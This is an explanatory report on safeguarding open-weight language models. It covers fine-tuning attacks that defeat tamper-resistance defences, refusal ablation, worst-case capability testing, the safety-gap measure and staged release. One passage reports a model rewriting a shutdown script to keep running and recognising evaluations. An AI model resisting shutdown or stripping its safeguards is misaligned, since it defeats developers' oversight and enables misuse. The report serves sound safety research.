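TAR also kept scores near chance for chemistry and cybersecurity. Averaged across the three areas, it lowered the model's scores on other subjects by 10.6 percentage points. It was much less effective at protecting refusals, as 63.9% of attempts to get past them still succeeded after fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledged that some kinds of fine-tuning were more effective against TAR than others, and thought later work could easily fix this.

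### Why the first results overstated durability

Qi and colleagues, from Princeton and Google, re-tested TAR and RepNoise on the models that their creators had released. At that point the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and 28 attacks. (The revised version claims hundreds of steps and 26 attacks.)

Qi and colleagues first repeated three of the original attacks on TAR with the original code, running each five times with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on hazardous biology to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of every attack passed 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy. The original RepNoise code had always presented the attack's training examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, RepNoise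 failed in much the same way as TAR, so an attacker could have beaten either defence by trying a few more times.

Qi and colleagues found that TAR made an attacker's training unstable in its first steps, which ruined some attacks, and they suspect that much of TAR's protection came from this instability. Small changes to the training settings avoided it and made the attacks more reliable.

The original researchers also measured and reported success in ways that made the defence look stronger than it was. An early TAR model scored about 25% when testers took its answer from the first token it produced, but above 45% when they put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its whole reply. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. The headline result was also an average over 28 attacks, even though an attacker would use whichever one worked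 best, and 20 of the 28 were the same attack on the same data with different settings.

In perhaps the most telling test, Qi and colleagues used no hazardous data. They fine-tuned a TAR model on its own retain set, the text whose knowledge the safeguard was meant to preserve, and most of the model's hazardous biology knowledge came back. Fine-tuning a RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. The attacker didn't need to supply the harmful information because neither defence had removed it.

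Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the field. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers have found that the best defences last only several hundred training steps. Part of this gap may come from the different units, since one step usually uses a batch of examples, and 300 steps with batches of 32 would use 9,600 examples. But most of it probably arises because developers test a defence against the same narrow kind of attack they trained it to resist.

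Qi and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from makers of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could make a similarly limited claim about a model, as long as its tests covered everything within that limit.

### How defended models fare now

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless data, fine-tuning on harmful data and interference with the activations. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers searched automatically over 40 sets of training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. This limit excludes attacks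 that make a model willing to help but too damaged to be useful.

StrongREJECT measures harmfulness by scoring answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. At least one attack pushed every model above 0.74 on this scale. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the creators of different defences. TAR did best, lowering the worst result from 0.88 to 0.76, but the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from not answering in the requested format, and most of the rest from wrong answers. CRL, a method related to circuit breaking, preserved the model's general ability but gave almost no protection against malicious attacks.

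Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Four ended up within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the models. Two others reduced Llama's MMLU-Pro score to below 0.1 and still failed to stop the attacks. TAR, the seventh, helped slightly on one model and not at all on the other two.

Because these versions used default settings, the researchers also tuned two defences against a weak attack, limited to 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful. Tuning helped a good deal in some cases. On Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model, a defence called Booster reduced harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But under a full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version of both defences.

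Larger models seem no safer. In a smaller trial, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, while the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83. All these tests measured refusals, so they don't show how well a model resists learning facts it didn't already know.

Attackers often don't need fine-tuning to bypass safeguards. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that two kinds of attack requiring far fewer resources raised success rates on defended models from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

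### What happens when the attack continues

Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defences and argue that each protects only against an attacker who stays within certain limits. Some keep the model safe only if its weights move a short distance. Others, such as TAR, train it to withstand short simulated attacks. Nothing in these defences preserves the protection once an attacker exceeds those limits.

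Three of the fifteen are "self-destruction" defences, which are meant to ruin the model when someone retrains it to be harmful. In one, SDD, the developer trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. An attacker who trains away this behaviour should also damage the model's ability to follow ordinary instructions. In another, SEAM, the developer arranges the weights so that getting better at harmful tasks makes the model worse at harmless ones.

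To test whether such protection lasts, the researchers applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, at three different learning rates. Fine-tuning made the model more harmful in all 72 defended runs. The average rise on StrongREJECT was 0.372, but the smallest was only 0.022. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

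In the one combination that withstood the attacks, a defence called VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model. But before the attacks, the defended model averaged 42.5% on four general tests, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. When the researchers attacked VAA on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose to 0.241 and the general score fell to 25.5%, about what guessing would achieve. A developer could count that as a success, since the attacker ended up with a nearly useless model.

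The trade-off between tamper resistance and capability is hard to avoid because knowledge and skills overlap inside a network. Tamirisa and colleagues note that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but this would also make the model useless.

### Gradient sealing

In September 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a defence meant to make a model's weights respond less to hazardous training data. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of gates, which control how much of a signal passes through. During fine-tuning, the weights that feed a gate change in proportion to the slope of the gate's response. When a gate's input is strongly negative, the slope is close to zero, so training hardly changes those weights.

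The method, called gradient sealing, has three steps:

1. **Expose:** the developer briefly fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on hazardous text.
2. **Localise:** the developer compares the copy with the original and picks out the gates whose inputs rose most.
3. **Seal:** the developer returns to the original model and trains it to keep the inputs to those gates strongly negative on hazardous text.

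In the last step, the developer adds a third term to the usual unlearning loss:

loss = suppression + λ₁ × seal + λ₂ × retention

The seal term is the average of max(0, u − τ)², where u is the input to a chosen gate and τ is a negative threshold. It is zero when the input is below the threshold and grows quadratically above it.

Li and colleagues tested the method on seven models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. They used WMDP questions for one model and facts about invented authors for the others. The table shows selected scores after an attack, where lower is better. "Different data" means the attacker's examples differed from those the developer used to build the defence.

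| Test | No defence | Best rival method | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, 7B model, different data | 65.4 | 34.8 | 34.1 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity, 7B model, different data | 43.8 | 31.1 | 30.2 |
| Invented authors, 1B model, different data | 16.3 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| Invented authors, 9B model, same data | 90.9 | 48.1 | 45.1 |
| Invented authors, 9B model, different data | 90.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |

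Gradient sealing came first or second in nearly every comparison, but the margins were often less than a point. On the largest model it gave no protection against new data, which is what a real attacker would use. The seal is also only partial. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the average slope of the chosen gates fell by about 24% on the developer's hazardous text.

The WMDP attacks were short, at 150 updates. RMU was the best rival on biology, with 34.8% accuracy, but under the longer attacks of Tamirisa and colleagues, accuracy with RMU climbed back to 64.9%. The two groups used different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a test that RMU passes is probably too easy to show that a defence is durable. No outside group's test has settled whether gradient sealing is durable.

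### Leaving part of the model out of the release

Developers can also decide during training which part of a model will hold a hazardous ability, so that they can remove it cleanly. Roland and colleagues add small modules to a network during pretraining and selectively update them so that each specialises in a subject such as virology or nuclear physics. Removing a module then leaves a model similar to one trained on filtered data.

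Filtering requires training a separate model for each set of permitted subjects, while a single training run can produce a modular model that covers every set. When Roland and colleagues compared the two methods on five sets, the modular model cost a fifth as much to train as the filtered models. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to approved laboratories through its own servers. So far the group has tested the method only on models of up to 5 billion parameters and against a small fine-tuning attack.

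*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, or experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The developer moves hazardous knowledge into chosen experts, then fine-tunes the model as usual. Because the router keeps sending hazardous text to those experts, whatever the model learns from it mostly stays there. The developer removes these experts before release. The public model still benefits from the fine-tuning without a matching rise in hazardous ability, and authorised users can have the full version.

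These designs avoid the main weakness of unlearning, because the published file should no longer contain the knowledge. But they share the weaknesses of filtering, and any hazardous knowledge that ends up in the wrong part of the network is still released. The withheld modules also create a new risk, since anyone who stole them could restore the ability without any training.

Developers could also build in resistance during pretraining, as Glarou and Jaggi did when they trained a model against medical text. Casper and colleagues suggest running tamper-resistance methods for longer or during pretraining, and training against a wider range of attacks.

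### Does resistance matter if an attack costs tens of dollars?

Even a defence that withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps might not stop many people. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, on the online discussion site EA Forum, argues this in detail. It estimates that the 10,000 fine-tuning steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, more than the $50 that Maiwald and colleagues suggest.

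Suppose a developer wants an attack to cost at least $10,000 for the next three years. If computing gets cheaper by a factor of 1.4 a year, the essay's figure for hardware alone, the attack must cost about $27,000 today, or about 140 times the $200 starting point. If better algorithms are included, the factor is roughly 4.2 a year and the attack must cost about $740,000, or about 3,700 times the starting point.

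Larger models might close some of this gap. The essay assumes that the cost of an attack, C, follows a power law:

C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ

N is the number of parameters, and C₀ is the known cost for a model of size N₀. If the number of steps stays the same and the cost per step grows in proportion to model size, k is 1. An attack that costs $200 on a 7-billion-parameter model would then cost $80,000 on one the size of Kimi K3. After three years, it would cost about $29,000 at the slower rate of decline and $1,100 at the faster one.

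The essay suggests that k could well be below 1, because larger models learn from fewer examples. The experiments on filtered protein and language models gave conflicting results on this. Resistance also has an upper limit, since nobody will pay more to undo a safeguard than to train an equivalent model from scratch. At the faster rate, a training run that costs $10 million today would cost about $32,000 in four years.

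The usual reply is that an attacker also needs suitable data and skill, and that computing power was never the main obstacle. The data argument is strong for models trained on filtered data or released without a module, because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much this hinders attackers in practice. The argument is weak for refusals and unlearning, since 64 harmful examples were enough to break a 70-billion-parameter model's refusals, and harmless text restored most of what TAR was supposed to have removed.

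Skill may be a temporary barrier. The essay calls this barrier fragile because AI companies are trying to build models that can do machine-learning research, and an attacker could use one as an assistant. A biological attacker also has to pay for more than fine-tuning. Someone who can afford to make and test a weapon in a laboratory is unlikely to be deterred by a $10,000 computing bill, and someone who can't may fail at the laboratory stage. A safeguard that makes fine-tuning more expensive would therefore stop a fairly narrow group of people.

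Resistance is more clearly useful against accidents, because a company adapting a model for its own customers isn't searching for the most damaging settings. Qi and colleagues regard protection against harmless fine-tuning as real progress, as long as developers claim no more than that. In the TamperBench tests, CRL made no difference to malicious attacks, but it reduced average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26 after fine-tuning on harmless data.

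## How is a model tested when anyone can modify it?

Testers use worst-case evaluation, which means modifying the model as a capable adversary would and measuring what it can do. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, and Thinking Machines did it before releasing Inkling in 2026. Both companies judged the results largely by comparison with models that people could already use, which becomes less reassuring as those models improve.

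### What prompting misses

In most safety tests, testers send prompts to a finished model and count the harmful replies. A harmful reply shows that the model can produce one, but testers who find none may have missed the right prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so nobody can try them all. Prompting therefore gives only a lower bound on the harm a model can do. The bound is especially loose for open-weight models, because an attacker can change the model as well as the prompt.

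Che and colleagues compare worst-case evaluation to structural engineering, where a building has to bear several times the load its designers expect. The evaluation still gives only a lower bound on the harmful behavior an attacker could elicit, since a better attack may exist, but that bound can be much higher than one from ordinary testing.

The researchers measured the difference on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used eight unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology, saved each model at eight points in its training, and added a publicly released TAR model. They then attacked every version in eleven ways, five that used only prompts and six that altered the weights or activations. The table shows the accuracy of the best version from each of five methods on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%.

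| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

With no more than 16 steps of fine-tuning and 128 examples, tampering brought back most of the knowledge that circuit breaking had seemed to remove. A tester who used only prompts would have thought nearly all of it was gone. RMU looked weaker than circuit breaking against prompts but held up better against tampering. TAR withstood both, but the model often had trouble writing fluently.

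Tampering tests can also help a company that never publishes its weights. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. AISI then contributed private prompt attacks that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 models. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to estimate, fairly cautiously, what undiscovered prompts might achieve. But all 65 models came from the same 8-billion-parameter original, so the pattern may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

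### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, turned this kind of test into a single measure. The safety gap is the difference between what a model can do for an attacker with its safeguards removed and what it can do with them in place:

safety gap = D(safeguards removed) − D(safeguards intact)

Here D is the model's effective dangerous capability, its ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. To measure D directly, testers would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing such a set would itself be dangerous. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate it from two safer measurements:

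D ≈ knowledge × compliance

Knowledge is the share of WMDP questions the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests it agrees to answer, whether or not the answer is right. To measure compliance, the researchers had a language model write 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They released the requests without answers.

Suppose a model answers 85% of the WMDP questions correctly and complies with 4% of harmful requests. Its D is about 0.03. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95%, D rises to 0.81 and the safety gap is 0.77. A smaller model with the same compliance rates but only 55% accuracy would have a gap of 0.50.

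Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on hazardous biology rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while versions with the safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. With safeguards in place, D stayed below 0.05 for every model except the 70-billion-parameter one, whose original version complied more often. With the safeguards removed, D rose with model size. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same trend. A developer that tested only the original versions would have seen almost no difference in danger between the smallest Llama model and the largest.

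Removing safeguards can damage a model, which limits its use to an attacker. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests and answers lowered the quality of the Llama models' replies to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with less damage to the larger models. Refusal ablation, which edits out a pattern in the model's activations associated with refusing, needs no training and left the quality of replies almost unchanged.

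The size of the gap can mislead if testers report it alone. If the 70-billion-parameter model had refused more reliably before modification, its gap would have been larger, but the modified model would have been no more dangerous. A model trained on filtered data might have a small gap because it has little hazardous knowledge, and a model with no safeguards has a gap of zero. For a release decision, D measured after the safeguards are removed is more useful than the gap.

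That number is rough too. A model that answered at random and complied with everything would score 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the two measurements may overstate the danger, because it assumes a model is as accurate on harmful questions as on the harmless WMDP ones. The score may also understate the danger, because the toolkit measures knowledge by the first token of an answer. When Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR, a similar shortcut missed much of the knowledge in an early version. On a server with eight H100 chips, the toolkit can remove safeguards only from models of up to about 300 billion parameters, roughly a ninth of Kimi K3's size.

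### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The safety gap compares two versions of the same model. A developer deciding whether to publish also needs to know the marginal risk, meaning how much the release would add to what attackers can already get elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that people should judge the risks of openness this way.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, by Wallace and colleagues, combined this comparison with a worst-case evaluation. They assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good training infrastructure, a way to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Such an attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train it a good deal further. This attacker is far more capable than a hobbyist who downloads a ready-made version with the refusals removed.

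Wallace and colleagues used the reinforcement-learning system with which OpenAI trains its own reasoning models. They started by rewarding gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero and general ability held up. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in two areas:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
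| Training | Specialist questions and exercises in finding faults in laboratory protocols, with a web browser | 264 hacking puzzles, with a command line and a web browser |
| Closed comparison | OpenAI's o3, in a version without refusals | o3 as released |
| Open comparison | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | None |
| Main tests | Four internal test sets and four from the non-profit SecureBio | Professional-level puzzles and five simulated networks |

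OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model could give novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. A fine-tuned gpt-oss that stayed below o3 would therefore be below that level.

In biology, the extra training helped considerably, partly because the model no longer refused. The model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that isn't in papers, but scored lower than o3 on the other three internal tests. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

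The results against open models were closer. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of R1 at finding errors in protocols, and statistically indistinguishable from all three rivals on long written answers. It was clearly ahead only on TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures they had used themselves and that aren't available online. That test may be closest to the help an attacker would need in a laboratory, so its result deserves more weight than each of the other three. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier.

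The training did very little to improve the model's cybersecurity performance. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional puzzles, but within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. None of the models got through any of the simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on such general skills.

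### How far the gpt-oss result can be trusted

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR believed the published study at least partly addressed all six recommendations that METR had marked as most urgent. One of these asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in protocols. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology evaluations on which scores had not passed the baseline, so METR thought it especially important in determining whether OpenAI would rate a model High.

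The comparisons are biased in both directions. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. Their comparison with o3 has the opposite bias. They used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what someone might extract by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into harmless parts, but real customers had to get past o3's refusals and risked losing their accounts. A modified open model with the same test scores is more useful to an attacker because it never refuses and nobody monitors its use.

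The attack may also have been too weak. Wallace and colleagues had relatively little specialist data, used simple tools, and did no further pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker with a good collection of such documents might have got further.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* came out on 5 August 2025, and the models were available under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any use. The cybersecurity findings were soon out of date. About a year later, Kimi K3 could occasionally complete a whole simulated network attack without any malicious fine-tuning.

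### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a similar assessment of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models of the time, so the main question was whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge and the ability to use it, in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other tests covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the models as agents with access to tools. Because Inkling accepts images and audio as well as text, the company also paired harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages, which shows whether a model refuses only the harmful prompts or anything that resembles them. In all of these tests, the results were similar to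 those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations had access to Inkling before its release:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including those about suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI, where Dombrowski and colleagues built the Safety Gap Toolkit, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking.
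- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised a test.

The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case abilities, and concluded from all this work that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines Lab ran a wider range of tests than OpenAI, covering some harms that have little to do with frontier capability. A chatbot that handles a suicidal user badly can do damage even if better models exist. The lab also accepts that matching existing models on dangerous capabilities isn't enough evidence of safety. It considered whether image and audio input, easy customisation or general accessibility might make a harmful ability easier to use. Wallace and colleagues left such factors out of their estimate and relied on test scores alone.

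Thinking Machines' main standard for Inkling was less strict than OpenAI's for gpt-oss. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models and also with a level of danger set in advance. Thinking Machines mainly asked whether Inkling was more dangerous than the models people could already download, so the result depends on how dangerous those models are.

### DeepSeek with and without its filters

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) measured how much protection an open-weight model loses when it runs without filters. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed the fee in advance with Concordia, a Chinese AI safety organisation, but had no say in the tests or the findings. The testers compared the August version of V4 Pro with its April predecessor, two other open models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

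In all five areas Concordia tested, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with tasks such as troubleshooting a failed laboratory experiment. This fits CAISI's estimate that the April version was about eight months behind the frontier.

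The model's safeguards were weaker than one might expect given its modest capabilities. When testers kept adapting their prompts to get past refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. The filters, which Concordia calls guardrails, improved resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With the filters on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

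The filters also seemed to make the model less likely to resist being switched off. It rewrote a shutdown script to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases without the filters and 12% with them. Concordia AI often saw signs on this type of test that the model recognised it was being evaluated, so its behaviour in ordinary use might be better or worse than these figures suggest.

Concordia did all its testing through an API and didn't alter the weights. Its "without guardrails" results therefore describe a model without filters but with its refusal training intact. Dombrowski and colleagues removed the refusal training too, as an attacker with a downloaded copy can. Concordia's results realistically show what an ordinary user gets from the download, but they are a lower bound on what an attacker could get.

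The study also suggests that marginal risk depends on more than capability. On capability alone, V4 Pro added little to what people could already download, but an attacker might prefer a slightly weaker model whose safeguards are easier to bypass. In discussing DeepSeek R1, Tse and colleagues argue that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model is easy to jailbreak, and that later fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards further. A comparison made on release day therefore can't establish how much harm may follow.

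### The case for proportional evaluation

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly test open models with methods designed for closed ones, which don't account for the particular risks of open weights. They propose a numbered set of "proportional evaluation" approaches and compare them with what developers reported for 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family fulfilled approaches one to four, and most fulfilled none.

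Testing with the filters on makes sense for a closed model, but attackers can remove an open model's filters, so the test would measure a version they won't use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires analysing its potential harms under malicious fine-tuning.

The main objection to tampering tests is the resources they require. Few developers can match those of OpenAI's imagined attacker, and Casper and colleagues warn that the tests need so much computing that they are especially hard to run across the thousands of models on a hosting site. If every release needed such a test, small developers might have to stop publishing, although most of their models pose little danger.

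How thoroughly a model is tested could instead depend on its abilities. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive evaluation, with an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release, for open models that exceed the best closed ones. A model that only reproduces cheap and widely available abilities would need much less testing. They also recommend deciding in advance what should trigger a retest, because the risk can change after the first comparison.

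It seems too lenient to reserve the full programme for models beyond the closed frontier, since open models have trailed closed ones for years and could become very dangerous without overtaking them. A cheap test for every reasonably capable model would help to identify dangerous models that this rule misses. The experiments by Che and colleagues needed at most 16 fine-tuning steps, and the Safety Gap Toolkit is free to use. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the improvement in their biology model came from removing refusals and training it with a browser. A small developer could therefore learn a good deal about a model's worst case without spending millions, and pay for specialist training only if the first results were worrying.

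### Can small increments add up?

Marginal risk is a sensible basis for a single decision. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of it. This reasoning becomes a problem when many developers apply it one after another.

Suppose a test of dangerous capability runs from 0 to 100, and the best open model scores 40. Developers agree that a release is acceptable if it raises the best open score by no more than ε points. After n releases, the best score Sₙ can be as high as:

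Sₙ = S₀ + n × ε

If ε is 3, the twelfth release can raise the score to 76. Anyone who would have refused at the start to publish a model that scores 76 will see one published anyway, even though every developer followed the rule. The baseline can't fall, because nobody can recall the earlier models.

Measurement error makes this worse. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their tests have confidence intervals several points wide. With a margin of error of four points, each developer in the example could truthfully report no significant difference from the previous model while the score kept climbing. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, so that a series of releases doesn't bring open models to high or critical risk without any obvious jump.

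Comparing a release with closed models doesn't solve the problem, because closed models improve too. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points on its capabilities index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models could stay that far behind indefinitely and still become far more capable than any model available today.

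A rising score on a capability test doesn't necessarily mean rising risk, because defences can improve too. A model that can exploit a certain class of software flaw is less dangerous after most people have installed the fixes. Thinking Machines uses this argument to support holding some models back temporarily and widening access in steps, since a model that is too risky today may be acceptable once defenders have prepared. The argument is stronger for software than for biology, because a company can patch a browser in days but nobody can reduce people's vulnerability to a virus that quickly. Even for software, it holds only if defenders keep up, which a comparison between two models doesn't measure.

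An absolute limit would stop the drift if its baseline stayed fixed. OpenAI's High level for biology refers to "meaningful counterfactual uplift" for novices, or help beyond what they could get otherwise. If "otherwise" includes the latest open models, each release raises the amount of help the next model can give before it reaches the High level. A developer can avoid this by always comparing against the tools available in a particular year. DeepSeek's new policy combines relative and absolute measures. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it ranks models against the strongest current open and closed models, but also requires those in the top tier to stay below critical thresholds.

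An absolute limit works only as long as every developer capable of crossing it chooses not to. Once any developer publishes a model above the limit, the others who hold back give up the benefits of release and prevent little additional harm. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

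## What can a developer arrange at release?

A developer can widen access in steps and learn from each step while it can still change or withdraw the model. The delay is useful only if people use it to fix the model or the systems it could attack. Once the weights are public, the only safeguards left are those the developer trained into them and any filters that users choose to run. Some methods let a developer hand over a model and keep some control of it, but nobody has shown them working at frontier scale.

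### From internal use to public download

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places ways of releasing a model on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged, hosted on a website or app, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. Staged release doesn't quite fit the scale because it usually means moving through several of the other levels over time. Developers can also "gate" hosted, API or downloadable access by choosing who gets it.

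A developer that intends to publish its weights has roughly five options along the way.

| Access | What users can do | What the developer can observe | Control that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff test the model | Everything, but only from its own staff | Complete |
| Monitored API | Send prompts and receive output | Requests, replies and patterns across accounts | It can block users, change filters or withdraw the model |
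| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a copy on the developer's servers | Also the training data and how each altered copy behaves | The same |
| Vetted download | Run and modify the weights on their own machines | Whatever recipients report | A contract, with little technical control |
| Public download | The same, for anyone | Download counts, public derivatives and reported incidents | None over existing copies |

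Vetted download is the least secure of the restricted options. Solaiman considers gating unreliable for downloadable models because researchers share things within their own circles and a recipient can send the files to someone else. Gating still makes the files harder to get. Even a hosted stage can end early if the developer's security is poor. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

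Who can use a model depends on more than its place on this scale. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from its accessibility, which depends on resources, how easy the model is to use and how useful it is for a given purpose. In early 2025, anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it took at least eight H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, excluding servers. DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million output tokens for its open-weight V3 model through its own API. Many users of an open model will therefore prefer to pay a company to run it, and that company can monitor and block them. Someone can also build a simple app that makes a model only experts could use accessible to far more people, including malicious ones, without changing the weights.

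### What a developer can learn before publishing

Internal testing finds the faults that staff think to look for. If a developer first offers the model through a monitored API, outside users may reveal other faults, like the flattery in GPT-4o, before the developer releases weights it cannot recall.

Hosted fine-tuning lets a developer see what people want to change and whether the model's refusals survive it, which an API that only accepts prompts cannot show. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a step towards open release will usually not want to restrict the training data, since the purpose is to observe realistic misuse. Users with bad intentions then have little reason to disguise their examples. Some harmful versions will exist for a while as a result, but on servers where the developer can delete them.

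Vetted downloads let outside researchers examine and attack the weights directly, but the developer then depends on them to report what they find.

These stages are unlikely to reveal much about a determined attacker, who can wait for the weights if they know that a release is coming and that the developer is watching until then. Staging is more useful for finding accidents, popular jailbreaks and unexpected uses.

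The protection from account checks, filters and monitoring ends when the weights are published, because these safeguards are not part of the weights. Improvements made during the earlier stages last, but a stage in which nobody changes anything only delays the risk. If the developer retrains the model to remove a fault, the published version won't have it, and a software flaw that an early user found and fixed stays fixed.

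### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI popularised staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It had built four sizes and released them from smallest to largest: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

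*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to the larger models during those nine months, either under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure interface for generating text. Cornell University studied how easily the model's text misled people, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model, and the University of Oregon tested it for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still detect the model's text after fine-tuning. In May, OpenAI also published sample outputs from all four model sizes so that others could train detectors before the largest model was released.

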